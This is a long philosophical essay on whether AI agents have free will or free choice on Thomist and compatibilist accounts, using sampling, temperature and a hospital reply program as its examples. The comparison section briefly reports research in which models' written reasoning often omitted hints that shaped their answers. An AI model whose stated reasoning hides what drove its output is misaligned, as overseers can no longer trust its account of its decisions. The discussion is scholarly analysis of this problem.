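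List doesn't think free choice requires unpredictability. Because he dislikes alcohol, his friends know which kind of drink he will order, but the choice is still up to him. He also thinks Martin Luther, who is supposed to have declared that he could do no other, could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. Aquinas could agree that a predictable choice can be free, since he expected astrologers to be right about most people.

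List ascribes free will to a system only where treating it as an agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. This excludes a chess computer, although considering every legal move and taking the one with the highest value sounds like a choice. We can explain the computer equally well as a rule that assigns the next position to each position on the board. The test also excludes a thermostat, which we could describe as believing that the room is too cold and wanting it warmer, but can explain equally well as a switch. An AI system so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice would qualify, as people do. In an earlier draft with the same title, List (2024) set a stricter test, requiring the agent view to be "explanatorily indispensable". In the later version, he requires good explanatory reasons for it.

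List doesn't claim that any current system meets the three conditions, but the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela does. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Martela applies them to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act, and attributes "functional free will" to these agents. His two cases, described in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, are Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Martela says that we need to assume such agents have free will to understand them and predict their behaviour, and he thinks the result applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

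The drone is hypothetical, so it can illustrate what the conditions imply but can't establish that any existing system meets them. The claim about current agents therefore rests mostly on Voyager. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but objects to the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will beside a "physical" one. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agency.

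### Does leaving out detail create options?

A Thomist can reply that List's alternatives appear only because the macro-level description leaves things out. If we know only that someone tossed a coin, we have to allow for both heads and tails. If we also know its exact speed and spin, we may be able to rule one out. Nobody would say the coin lost an option when we learned more. Similarly, "cannot" seemed possible in the hospital's case only because we didn't mention the batch size.

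List has a good answer to the coin objection. He says that openness at a higher level is common, and he never treats it as enough for free will. The coin has no goals and controls nothing. He can also deny that leaving out detail is a kind of ignorance. The committee member's intention explains why he raised his arm better than the state of every neuron would, because the neural description would include countless details that made no difference. Software engineers describe what an application does without mentioning electric currents, and they still know everything they need to know.

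This supports the reality of higher-level explanations more than it supports the claim that the agent settles which option it takes. If the program's goals and beliefs fix its reply to Marta, only one reply is possible even at the macro-level, and the program lacks the alternatives List describes. If they leave both replies open, the batch size settles which one it gives, and the program doesn't control the batch size, which has nothing to do with its reasons.

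List could say that control begins later, with the intention. Once the program intends to grant the week, the intention makes the difference to the email it sends, and neither of his conditions concerns what produced the intention. He could add that the same problem arises for people. If Marta's goals and beliefs leave both Bristol and Leeds open, something still has to settle what she intends. Libertarian interpreters say that Marta settles it herself, but they struggle to explain how this differs from the intention merely arising in her. The objection is serious, but libertarians who press it against List also need to answer it.

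The other Thomist reply is that perception and desire can explain an animal's behavior well even if the animal has no free choice. Zoologists explain a sheep's flight by saying that it noticed a wolf and wanted to get away, and this may well explain more than any account of the sheep's nerves. If we describe the sheep's state coarsely enough, it could also either run or stay, and its fear makes the difference. The sheep therefore seems to pass List's test. List would probably accept this, since he thinks free will comes in degrees and finds it plausible that great apes have it. Aquinas, however, grants the sheep only a "conditional freedom" and denies it free choice. A being can therefore have what List calls free will and still lack free choice in Aquinas's sense.

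Ramelow and List agree that a thermostat isn't free. List's reason is that we have a simple alternative explanation of what it does, which wouldn't be true of a sufficiently complicated thermostat. Ramelow's reason is that a thermostat can't change its most basic setting, while people can change their minds. Making the thermostat more complicated might not give it that ability. Aquinas would have to qualify Ramelow's reason, because he thinks people can't change their most basic setting either, which is wanting to be happy.

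List's comparison with gravity also has a weakness. Gravity is the best explanation we have of falling bodies, but engineers already have a complete account of how the hospital's program produces its replies, down to each addition. If someone found a short theory that predicted the replies without mentioning goals, the program would stop counting as an agent, as the chess computer did, although nothing in it had changed. List can say that only our evidence would have changed, since he treats explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition. That is consistent, but it means a program's complexity gives us reason to call it an agent only while we lack a simpler account.

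He can also ask why a complete low-level account should count against the program but not against Marta, since there is presumably a complete account of her too, in terms of cells and chemistry. A Thomist like Ramelow says there isn't, because her intellect has no organ, so a description of her reasons isn't a coarse description of anything bodily. A Thomist who gives up the premise that the intellect has no organ can't give this answer.

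### What follows on each reading of Aquinas

On the libertarian readings, determinism alone rules out choice, because the hospital's program can't decide differently with everything else the same, whether or not it understands Marta's email or weighs her interests. Andrews's reading also rules out free choice here. List's alternatives wouldn't satisfy any of these interpreters, because those alternatives exist only when some of the conditions are left unspecified.

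The preprint *Free Will* argues similarly without relying on Aquinas. It seeks a definition of free action that could cover animal colonies and AI systems as well as individual people, and concludes that the strong version of free will is impossible in a fully deterministic world.

On Hause's and Pasnau's compatibilist readings of Aquinas, a program's output isn't ruled out as a choice just because the program's state determines it. Whether it is a choice depends on how the program judged, if it judged at all. Passing List's test wouldn't be enough to establish a choice, because his definitions of belief and desire don't require any grasp of the good as such.

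Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tries to show by experiment that a deterministic model can meet compatibilist conditions. Porter set a language model's temperature to zero, gave it moral dilemmas, then added complications such as social pressure or a personal relationship with someone affected. The model revised its judgments, and Porter concludes that it deliberates, responds to reasons and has a form of free will. Porter would have rejected the hypothesis if the model's decisions had stayed the same. But almost any language model produces different text when given a different prompt, and a sheep also changes its behaviour when the wolf leaves. The experiment shows that the output depends on the considerations in the input. To satisfy Hause or Pasnau, Porter would also have to show that the model compared those considerations as reasons for and against an end of its own.

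## Does random sampling make an output a choice?

The hospital in Bristol could switch its program from greedy decoding to sampling. Marta's email would then no longer determine the reply, so the program might grant her the extra week on one run and refuse it on the next. If a fixed output can't be a choice because only one reply was possible, sampling seems to remove that obstacle.

Aquinas wouldn't think random sampling makes an output a choice. Some things are open only in the sense that something else has yet to determine what they do, whereas a person who chooses determines this herself.

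### Passive and self-determined openness

In the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether God had to will the things he made. He considers an objection based on Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle, who held that a thing indifferent between two outcomes does nothing until something else inclines it to one of them. On this view, if God's will were indifferent about creatures, something prior to God would have to determine it. Aquinas agrees that a "naturally contingent cause" needs an external power to determine it, but he says God's will isn't that kind of cause and determines itself.

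Aquinas explains the difference more fully in the *Contra Gentiles*, his long defence of Christian doctrine. A power may be open to opposites because it is still incomplete, like the intellect of someone in doubt, who hasn't yet found the principles that would decide the question. It may also be open because its goal doesn't depend on either alternative. Aquinas's example is an art that can use different instruments to do the same work equally well. A carpenter with two equally good chisels, for instance, already has everything the work requires. Aquinas considers the first kind of openness an imperfection and the second a kind of superiority, because the art "dominates both alternatives".

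The doubter's openness is passive, because something else has to settle the matter. The carpenter's is self-determined, because he settles it himself by reason.

Both texts are about God, and Aquinas doesn't think human beings settle things as independently as God does. But he adds in the same chapter that our own will also tends without necessity towards things that merely suit its end. Marta's openness seems to be partly passive and partly self-determined. On Monday she doesn't know whether the Bristol ward is well run, and a phone call could settle that for her. By Thursday, when she knows as much as she is going to know and sees that she could live well in either city, her position is more like the carpenter's.

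The sampling program's openness is passive. The model's scores for "can", "may" and "cannot" don't determine which word the program outputs on their own, so a number from a generator has to settle it. The program is even further from choosing than the doubter, because his doubt is at least ended by a reason that bears on the question, while the number 0.95 has no bearing on whether Marta should have another week.

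Having the generator inside the same computer doesn't mean the program settles the matter itself in Aquinas's sense, because a falling stone also has an inner source of motion. The carpenter determines himself because he understands what the work needs. The generator's number doesn't depend on Marta's message, so it would have been 0.95 even if she had written to ask about parking.

Aquinas makes a related point about animals in *De veritate*. He says that an animal's power to move, considered in itself, is no more inclined to one opposite than to the other. A sheep's legs can carry it towards the wolf or away from it. But its judgment about the wolf is fixed, so being able to move either way doesn't give it free choice.

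Chance wouldn't give the sheep free choice either. Hoffmann and Michon note that Aquinas allows for chance in nature, so an animal might be able to behave differently in exactly the same circumstances. They deny that this is a power to do otherwise, because it depends on chance and not on the animal's control. If a random twitch kept a sheep standing in front of the wolf, we wouldn't say that it had chosen to stay.

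### The thousand replays

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will, devised a thought experiment about undetermined actions. Alice has to either tell a painful truth or lie, and she tells the truth, although nothing determined that she would. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute before she told the truth and lets it run again, many times. Sometimes Alice tells the truth and sometimes she lies, and the proportion gradually settles near some figure. Someone who had watched several hundred replays would conclude that what Alice did in the next one would be a matter of chance. The original occasion was no different from the replays, so it's hard to see how telling the truth was up to her then.

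Nobody can do this to Alice, but engineers can come close with the hospital's program. If they run it 1,000 times on Marta's email at temperature 1, with fresh random numbers each time, the reply will begin "We can" about 670 times, "We may" about 240 times and "We cannot" about 90 times. The standard deviation for "We can" is the square root of 1,000 × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 15, so in 19 out of 20 such experiments, roughly 640 to 700 replies would begin that way.

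Suppose run 12 gives "can" and run 13 gives "cannot". Both runs used the same weights and email, and produced the same scores and probabilities. Only the generator's number differed, at 0.41 in run 12 and 0.95 in run 13. The model therefore contributed the same thing to both runs.

The model did contribute the proportions. If Marta had asked for one extra day instead of a week, and "can" had scored 3 instead of 2, the reply would have begun with "can" about 840 times. So the model explains why the program grants Marta's request more often than it refuses, but not why it refused in run 13. The weight in a loaded die likewise explains why it usually lands on six, but the die doesn't choose to land on six.

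List has reason to agree. If Marta asks why the program wrote "cannot" instead of "can", the answer is that the generator produced a high number. The program also seems to fail his test for control, because its goals and beliefs, if it has any, are the same at the start of all 1,000 runs, yet in a third of them the reply doesn't begin with "can". He might still find control later in the reply, if "cannot" led the program to form an intention to refuse that shaped the rest of the email, though the draw would have produced that intention.

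List thinks a deterministic system can have options, so on his account free will doesn't require sampling. Sampling can also weaken a system's control if it happens at the wrong point.

### Is Marta's choice luck too?

The same argument is also a problem for libertarian readers of Aquinas. If God replays Marta's Thursday night 1,000 times, she might accept the job in 670 replays and refuse it in 330. Her thoughts, reasons and character are the same in every replay until she decides. It is hard to say what more she contributed when she accepted than when she refused.

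Hoffmann and Michon can answer with agent causation. The replays differ in Marta's act of settling the question, when she gives one set of reasons more weight. Her power to do this is more than "the simple absence of determining causality", so it would be a mistake to look for an earlier contribution from her.

The sampling program has nothing that corresponds to this. It may have had something like a reason to refuse, since its instructions might mention that the wards are short of nurses. But that consideration didn't gain any weight in run 13, since "cannot" had a probability of 0.09, the same as in run 12.

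Van Inwagen argues that agent causation doesn't help. Someone watching the replays would see Marta cause an acceptance in some and a refusal in others, and would still think it a matter of chance which she would cause next.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has questioned an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that the proportion would settle near some figure, as it does with repeated coin tosses. That would follow if each outcome had a fixed probability, but a libertarian doesn't have to accept that free acts have fixed probabilities. Marta and the program differ here, because we know that the program's results will settle near 67%, the probability that the softmax function assigns.

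Buchak's point weakens the comparison with coin tosses. But an event could have no fixed probability and still merely happen to someone, so libertarians must also claim that Marta settles the outcome. People who don't believe in agent causation will reject that claim, and the replays give them no reason to accept it.

The luck objection is still stronger against the program than against Marta. We know that a number unrelated to her request settled the word in run 13, but nobody knows of anything like that in Marta's case. If neuroscientists found that a random event in her brain settled the question, whatever weight she gave her reasons, a libertarian Thomist would have to admit that she hadn't chosen.

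Sampling doesn't help make an output a choice on Hause's and Pasnau's compatibilist readings either, since on those readings Marta could choose freely and still accept in every replay. If a program made judgments, sampling would make its outputs depend less on them.

### Seeds and physical noise

In van Inwagen's experiment, God restores everything, which for a program with a pseudorandom generator would include the seed. With the same seed, the program would give the same reply in all 1,000 runs. The engineers get different replies only because they change the seed, which is like giving Alice a slightly different past each time.

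So a seeded program lacks even the openness that libertarians require, and the argument from determinism still applies to it when it samples. The seed, weights, input and algorithm together fix the output, and the program controls none of them.

If the program took its numbers from a physical source such as radioactive decay, and decay really is undetermined, then an exact replay could end with a different reply, and the argument from determinism would no longer apply. Electrical noise might not be enough, because it can be impossible to predict in practice and still be fully determined. Physicists also disagree about whether quantum events such as decay are undetermined, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic.

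But the luck objection would apply just as before, because an atom's decay is no more related to Marta's request than a formula's output is. With the Gumbel-max method, engineers could store a year's worth of noise in a file, either recorded from a decaying substance or produced by a seeded generator. The model would give Marta's email the same scores with either file, and nobody could tell from the replies which one the engineers had used. A libertarian can say that only the physical source provides the openness that free choice requires, but she would still have to locate the choice in something other than the noise.

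Some people think human brains are free because some events in them are undetermined. If such events are enough for free choice, then the decaying atoms should be enough for the program. If they aren't enough for the program, human freedom must depend on something else as well.

### Two equally good options

Randomness seems most useful when an agent has no reason to prefer either of two options. In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*, an objector uses the case of a hungry man between two equal portions of food as the first half of an argument for determinism. The objector then says that if a person can't choose an option that is only as good as another, he certainly can't choose one that seems worse, so he must always choose whatever seems best.

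Aquinas's hungry man breaks the tie by finding some respect in which one portion is better. If a program scored "can" and "may" at 2 and "cannot" at 0, sampling at temperature 1 would pick "can" and "may" about 47% of the time each. Greedy decoding would typically pick whichever came first in the vocabulary list. Neither method involves finding a respect in which one word is better, because by that stage all the considerations have been combined into a single score for each word.

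An AI agent could come closer to what Aquinas describes by producing more text before it replies. It might write that Marta needs a clear answer and that "may" would leave her unsure whether she has the week. This text would then raise the score of "can", so a consideration relevant to her request would break the tie. If the program sampled the text, chance would still have affected which considerations came up.

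Sampling also answers the second half of the objector's argument, though not in the way Aquinas would want. The program doesn't always take the highest-scoring option, since "may" appears in 24% of the replies to Marta. But the program takes "may" without finding anything better about it. When Marta takes an option that at first seemed worse, it's because she has come to see something good in it that she hadn't given enough weight.

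### Drawing lots

When people can't find a reason to prefer one option, they sometimes toss a coin. Aquinas discussed this practice in his article on casting lots. In the text published by CCEL, he divides lots by what people want to find out, which may be who should receive something (such as a possession, an honour or a punishment), what they ought to do, or what is going to happen. According to the Catholic Treasury Network website's paraphrase, he held that drawing lots to share out goods or decide who wins a prize isn't divination, but drawing them to decide what to do, on the assumption that fate rules our lives, is divination and a sin.

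Aquinas also discussed casting lots in a letter to a friend, *De Sortibus* (translated in 1963). According to the description of the 2021 edition, he wrote it around 1270, after someone asked whether lots could be used to seek God's will in appointing a bishop.

Suppose two nurses both want Christmas Day off and the ward can spare only one. They agree to draw straws, and the loser works. Neither chose which of them would work, since the draw determined that. But both chose to be bound by the draw, and that choice can have all the features Aquinas requires. They wanted a fair outcome, compared drawing straws with arguing, and accepted the result of the comparison.

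Sampling is like the straw, so the question is who chose to draw it. The program didn't, since it doesn't set its own temperature. Marta didn't either, and she probably doesn't know that her reply depended on a draw. Someone at the hospital may have chosen the setting or accepted a default that the model's developer chose.

That setting affects how likely an applicant is to be refused immediately. At temperature 0.5, about 16 in every 1,000 replies to Marta's email would begin with "cannot", and at temperature 2 about 186 would. A technician who raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would make an immediate refusal almost twelve times as likely, without having read any of the emails. If he understood this, he chose how much to leave to chance, but he didn't choose to refuse Marta. If he thought the setting only made the replies sound livelier, he didn't choose how much to leave to chance either.

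An agent could set its own temperature, or that of another program it uses. But the number it set would itself be an output, taken from the agent's scores by greedy decoding or sampling, so we would have to ask again whether that output was a choice.

The comparison with lots also suggests when sampling is reasonable. The nurses draw straws because they can't both have the day off. But if the hospital has enough time to give every applicant another week, there is nothing to share out, and sampling could give two applicants who sent the same email different answers for no reason. It would be worse if a manager asked the program whether he ought to grant Marta's request and took the sampled answer as considered advice. He would then be using lots to find out what he ought to do, and he would be mistaken about where the answer came from even if he didn't believe in fate.

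### Chance proposes and a score selects

Chance might be more useful before the decision. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) describes a family of two-stage models of free will that goes back to the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In the first stage, several possibilities come up, some of them perhaps at random. In the second, the agent picks one without any further use of chance. These models are attractive because chance in the first stage gives the agent real alternatives, but the decision itself isn't random.

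Marta's week could fit this model. On Wednesday a colleague happens to mention a nurse who works three days a week in another city, and it occurs to Marta that she could ask Bristol for the same arrangement. She hears about the nurse by luck, but her judgment that three days would suit her isn't luck.

In Sanchis's model, an agent first makes a predictable choice, then calls it into question, and finally makes another choice at random. For example, an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres drives if it's raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is fine. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but something may trigger a switch, after which it picks at random between walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is. Sanchis argues that the agent would be like an accounting program without the random part and would behave erratically without the predictable part.

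An agent that reconsiders what it was about to do resembles Marta on Tuesday, when she examines Monday's conclusion, but Marta had a reason to drop that conclusion. Sanchis allows the agent to be partly or completely ignorant of what triggers its switch, and the switch leads to a random draw. If the agent ends up driving on a sunny day, it has no reason to drive. A programmer could add such a switch to the hospital's program in a few lines, and the program would be no closer to choosing.

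Some AI systems work more like James's model. They sample several complete answers, score them with another program, and return the one with the highest score. Suppose the hospital's system samples eight replies to Marta. Each has a 0.91 probability of not beginning with "cannot", so the probability that at least one begins with that refusal is 1 − 0.91⁸, or about 0.53.

Even with the same model writing the candidates, the reply the system sends depends on how they are scored. If the scoring program always ranks replies that begin with "can" highest, the system will send one of those unless all eight candidates begin with something else, which would happen in fewer than one run in 6,000. If it always ranks "cannot" highest, the system will refuse Marta in 53% of runs, or in about 95% with 32 candidates.

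As a system samples more candidate replies, the type of reply it sends depends less on chance and more on how it scores them. The scores also help explain why it sent one reply instead of another, which sampling a single reply doesn't do. The result still depends partly on chance, because the system can't send a reply it never sampled.

Sampling provides variety here, and a seeded generator provides it as well as radioactive decay would. In the passage Sanchis quotes, the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a theory of "simple deterministic free will" that doesn't involve chance. In this theory, one part of the system computes the possible actions and their consequences, and another decides which action is preferable and does it. A compatibilist could accept this version without giving up anything that matters to her.

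A libertarian Thomist would find both versions inadequate. Once the eight candidates exist, the scoring program can give only one result, apart from ties and rounding. The outcome is open only while the system produces the candidates, but this reading of Aquinas requires it to be open when the agent chooses. The same problem arises for Marta if the model describes her correctly. It was luck that her colleague mentioned the other nurse, and if her judgment then had to follow from the options she had in mind, libertarians would say she still lacked control over her choice.

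Another of Aquinas's examples shows that testing options and taking the best isn't enough for choice. A hound following a stag comes to where three roads meet. It sniffs the first and the second, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons or chooses, and traces the order in its behaviour to its maker, as he does with clocks. One could likewise say that the order in the hospital's system comes from the people who trained the scoring program.

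But the example doesn't prove that every system that tests options is like the hound. Aquinas's evidence is the uniform behaviour of a species, which has little bearing on a system that can weigh considerations its makers never thought of. If the hospital's system makes a choice, it does so in the scoring, and only if the scoring amounts to a judgment. Even then, something would also have to want the option judged best.

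## Does an AI agent that weighs options judge freely?

Suppose the hospital in Bristol now has its program draft several replies to Marta, write out points for and against each, check the staff rota and send the reply that comes out best. From outside, this looks like deliberation followed by choice. The hound looked clever in the same way when it worked out which road the stag had taken, and Aquinas answered that example by comparing animals with clocks.

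Aquinas gives the comparison in the second article of Question 13, in New Advent's *Summa Theologiae*. He starts from the principle in Aristotle's *Physics* that a mover causes the movement in the thing that moves. The mover's power therefore shows in the movement. An arrow flies straight at the target as though its own reason guided it, but the reason is the archer's. The same is true of clocks and every other device people build. Aquinas adds that natural things are related to God's art as man-made things are to human art, so the cleverness of bees, spiders and dogs shows God's reason, not their own.

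If orderly behaviour can come from somebody else's reason, it doesn't prove that the thing behaving has reason. But having a maker doesn't prove that a thing lacks reason either, because Aquinas thinks that God made people too. *The cognitive capacity of free will* (Calì, 2023) quotes a passage by Mark Twain in which a rat smells something, infers a cheese and finds it, and an astronomer infers an unseen planet and finds it. Twain considers both of them machines and gives all the credit to their Maker.

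Aquinas would answer that God gave the astronomer the power to judge his own judgments. The comparison with clocks doesn't establish this, so he adds a sign that animals lack the power, which is that all things with the same nature act in the same way. The hospital's program does badly on that test. If two hospitals ran the same model with the same instructions and greedy decoding, on software that gave repeatable results, they would send Marta identical replies, which is more uniform than the behavior of swallows. But two copies of a model are more like one swallow duplicated than two different swallows, and nobody knows whether an exact copy of Marta would act as she does.

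### Does the comparison cover trained systems?

Engineers who train a language model choose its structure, its training text and a measure of success, and then a procedure adjusts the weights. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for, whereas a clockmaker knows what each wheel is for. Leo XIV (2026) makes much the same point in *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that developers have "cultivated" current AI systems more than "built" them, because they set up a framework within which the intelligence "grows". He adds that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how the systems work.

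This weakens the comparison. If no engineer conceived the order in the program's replies, that order doesn't come from an engineer's reason the way a clock's does. A defender of Aquinas might say that the archer doesn't work out the arrow's position at each moment either. But the archer does aim at the target, and nobody who trained the model was aiming at a reply to Marta.

A better defense appeals to the training text. People wrote it, mostly for reasons, and training made the model's output resemble it. On this view, the order in the replies comes from the reason of a very large number of people. That is a plausible account of where the order came from. Still, a child also picks up most of her patterns of argument from other people, and we don't conclude that she has no judgment of her own.

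Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, a Thomist discussion of whether machines could be virtuous, defends a position close to Aquinas's. He imagines a program that corrects text from a dictionary and begins, without further instruction, to handle words the dictionary lacks. He accepts that this new disposition might not reduce to what the programmer put in, and that such behaviour might look like a rudimentary case of the purposes Aristotle found in nature. But he holds that it still depends on purposes engineers introduced, and that an AI system, as an aggregate of parts, has no intrinsic goals.

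The point about aggregates matters more than the point about engineers. A sheepdog herds because breeders wanted dogs that herd, but the herding is still the dog's own. Tabaczek can say that a dog is a single living thing and a computer isn't. This is a respectable view, but it comes from Aristotle's theory of what makes something one thing, and nothing about how AI is trained shows that it's true.

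Aquinas also discussed training, though of animals. In aquinas.cc's *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, an objector argues that people show their free choice by responding to commands, and that animals respond to rewards and threats too. Aquinas replies that an animal remembers past rewards and blows, and so sees one thing as friendly and another as hostile. After a beating, fear leads it to obey the trainer's signal. Training requires only that the animal's body can act in more than one way. People differ because they can use a judgment of reason to accept or refuse the same thing put to them in the same way.

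Developers train language models partly with feedback, making high-scoring outputs more probable. Leo calls this kind of learning "statistical adaptation" and says it doesn't imply inner growth. If Aquinas is right about animals, the fact that a model learned to give good answers isn't evidence of free choice. It isn't evidence against free choice either, since people also learn from rewards.

Whether an AI agent that weighs options judges freely depends on whether it meets the conditions Aquinas sets for free judgment when he explains why no limited good compels the will. The agent must grasp what is good as good, compare its options, be able to judge its own judgment, and move itself to act.

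### Grasping a good as good

In the *Contra Gentiles* chapter that CCEL titles *That Subsistent Intelligences have Free Will*, Aquinas argues that an agent can settle its own judgment only if something more general than the object in front of it guides the judgment. This is why the agent needs a general idea of the good. The sheep judges that the wolf is harmful and can't question that judgment. Marta has an idea of the good that covers salaries, Sundays with her father and quiet evenings, so she can compare each option with it. Because the idea covers so many things, it doesn't determine which option she takes.

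The translator illustrates this in a note with the example of newsboys bawling in the street. Thinking that nuisances should be stopped, or even that bawling newsboys should be stopped, leads to action only when one thinks that this newsboy should be stopped now, whatever the trouble and expense. The translator adds that, as far as he can see, the argument shows only that general judgments don't necessitate particular actions.

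That caution applies to the program too. The hospital has told it to treat applicants well, and both granting Marta a week and refusing her promptly and honestly would fit that instruction. The same words on a wall notice would also leave both options open, so the fact that a rule doesn't settle a case is not evidence that anything understands the rule.

An agent's ability to question the end itself would be better evidence that it judges freely. Aquinas says that a doctor, as a doctor, doesn't choose whether to aim at health, because health is where his reasoning starts. But he adds that health also serves the good of the soul, so for someone responsible for souls, health or sickness can be a matter of choice. One could test whether the hospital's agent can treat its own ends this way by telling it to keep every ward staffed and seeing whether it ever points out that one ward is so badly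 run that patients would be better off elsewhere. A language model can write such an argument fluently, which shows that, unlike a sheep, it can relate an end to a further end in words.

Thomists doubt that an AI understands the words it produces. In *Does AI Have a Soul?*, a lecture for the Thomistic Institute, Lazzari (2025) denies that AI has genuine abstraction, which means forming a general concept from particular cases, or intentionality, the property of being about something. Some experiments bear on abstraction, because researchers can find a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept, and add or remove it. But a Thomist can reply that such a pattern is only another particular thing. A list of numbers, like a printed word, stands for many cases because some mind takes it to. No measurement could refute this reply, since any pattern it found would also be particular.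 The same reply applies to patterns in Marta's brain. Thomists accept this because they don't think she understands with her brain.

Leo gives a different reason, closer to ordinary experience. He says that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and don't know "from within" what love, work or friendship mean. He concludes that they don't judge good and evil or understand what they produce. A program that has never missed anyone might well write the right words about Marta's father without knowing what she would lose by moving.

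This persuasively describes what current systems lack, but as an argument about free choice it goes further than Aquinas, who thinks that angels choose freely without bodies. It also fits poorly with Leo's remark, in the paragraph before, that the internal representations of these systems remain unknown. His denial can't rest on an inspection of them, so it must rest on the systems' lack of a life in the world. He also warns that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date.

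### Comparing options

For Aquinas, choice requires an earlier comparison but is not the comparison itself. The obvious place to look for a comparison in the hospital's agent is the reasoning it writes before it replies. That reasoning might produce the reply or merely come before it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a test of whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. Researchers put hints about the answer in the prompts. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases.

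Suppose Marta's email mentions an aunt on the hospital's board. The program grants her the week, and its written reasoning covers the rota and fairness to other applicants but never the aunt. If the program refuses the same request when the email leaves out the aunt, then mentioning her made the difference, and the comparison it wrote down isn't the one that decided the outcome.

The written reasoning may still affect the reply, since it becomes part of the model's input. Engineers could test this by deleting or reversing the sentence about the rota and letting the model continue. If the reply changed as the edit would suggest, the sentence had some effect. Reasoning that passes this test can still leave out the aunt. Aquinas's condition concerns whether a comparison led to the act, so the editing test bears on it more directly than the hints do.

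People also leave things out when they explain their choices. The survey cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. Marta, for example, didn't realize on Monday that she was comparing her salary with her brother's. If an incomplete account ruled out judgment, it would rule out a good deal of human judgment. Calì lists a machine's inability to explain why it took a particular path as one of three ways its activity differs from human action. The hint experiments give him some support, but the human experiments suggest that this is a difference of degree.

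If an agent really compares its options, its preference also shouldn't depend on how they happen to be presented. Engineers could test this by asking the hospital's program 100 times whether it is better to give Marta the week or hold her to Friday, then asking 100 more times with the options reversed. If it favoured the week 90 times when that option came first but only 15 times when it came second, the order would explain most of the result. If the figures were 90 and 88, something about the options themselves would probably explain it. Rerunning the question in the same order couldn't distinguish these cases, because a program that always took the first option would give the same answer every time. With greedy decoding, reruns show even less, since they mostly repeat the same arithmetic.

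Wording and conclusions can differ in stability. In Verma's tests, a change of attention software altered many answers but hardly changed the most affected model's accuracy. Those questions had correct answers, but the choice between Marta's convenience and the ward's has no answer key, so a steady preference there would be harder to establish.

Consistency isn't enough for judgment, since Aquinas treats uniform behaviour as a sign of instinct. But a woman considering a job in Bristol wouldn't be judging the job if her view depended on the typeface of the letter. A judgment should respond to relevant changes and not to irrelevant ones. Porter's experiment tested only whether a model's moral judgments change, and it used social pressure as one way to change them. Social pressure is often a bad reason to change a moral judgment, so a model that gives in to it may be showing a lack of judgment.

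### Judging one's own judgment

Aquinas holds that freedom is rooted in the power to judge one's own judgment, so the experiments most relevant to his account test whether models can report their own internal states.

A model trained on human writing can describe an inner life convincingly whether or not it has access to its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a method called concept injection. Researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity during a task, then ask the model to report on its own state. Because they know which concept they added, they can check whether the report is accurate. When they injected the pattern for text in capital letters, a model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The paper concludes that current models have a limited, functional kind of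 introspective awareness and can answer questions about their own states accurately in some circumstances. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiments, did best.

A model might pass such a test by inferring the injection from its own strange output. *Latent Introspection* (2026) makes that harder by injecting a concept only while the model processes earlier text, then removing it before asking whether an injection took place. When the question was plain, the model's most likely answer was "no", with or without an injection. When the prompt also explained how a model might gain access to its earlier states, the detection rate rose to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6%. The model must have used information that it stored while processing the earlier text.

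The model still missed about six in ten injections, and its performance depended on how the researchers framed the question. So a model's denial that it has inner states is weak evidence, about as weak as its claim to have them.

The survey also reports that Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and that the result suggests the model has access to information that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Song and colleagues asked models to make judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

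When Marta reviewed her judgment on Tuesday, she had to recall it, find out what it rested on and assess what she found. Concept injection is relevant to recall and, to some extent, to finding out what an output rested on, but it doesn't test whether a model can assess what it finds. Experimenters also planted the state that the model detects, so it isn't a conclusion that the model reached. *Latent Introspection* claims only that models can report interventions, and explicitly doesn't claim that they monitor their own thinking.

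A closer test would let the hospital's agent reach a conclusion on a bad basis, for example by misreading the rota, and then see whether it found the mistake and withdrew the conclusion. Porter counts something like this as self-evaluation, in a model that reviews its earlier decisions when prompted and is supposed to correct those that conflict with its goals. Nobody told Marta to review hers, but people often reconsider because a friend asks them a question, and an engineer could easily make the program review every draft. It would matter more whether the program's review had to come out one way, and the libertarian readers of Aquinas would say that it did.

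A recent interpretation, *Aquinas on judgment and the active power of reason*, makes the condition stricter. It argues that reason is self-reflective in a special way, because judging includes grasping the point of what one is doing. A person controls her judgment because the aim of judging guides her while she judges. On this reading, Marta already had control on Monday, before Tuesday's review, because she was trying to get the answer right. That aim is also why she could later recognize that she had got it wrong.

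If so, a model's reports about itself can't show that it meets the condition, however accurate they are, because they come from one process examining another, and the condition concerns the process that does the judging. Evidence that truth guided that process would be hard to find. The agent might pass over a likely reply because it was false, but a filter that removed false replies would have the same effect.

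In *Will Technology Help Humanity to Grow and Flourish?*, a conference paper presented as work in progress, Larrey (2020) draws a stronger conclusion from self-reflection. Like Ramelow, he argues that the intellect is non-physical because it can turn back on itself, which Aquinas calls a complete return (*reditio completa*). Larrey thinks this also separates humans from animals. He bases his argument about machines mainly on life. We call a person conscious in contrast to someone who is asleep or in a coma, and he thinks this contrast doesn't apply to a laptop, whose "sleep" only halts some tasks to save electricity. Larrey doesn't discuss free choice by name. But if judging one's own judgment takes a complete return, and only something immaterial can make one, then the hospital's agent can't judge freely, even with a detection rate of 100%.

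### Moving oneself to act

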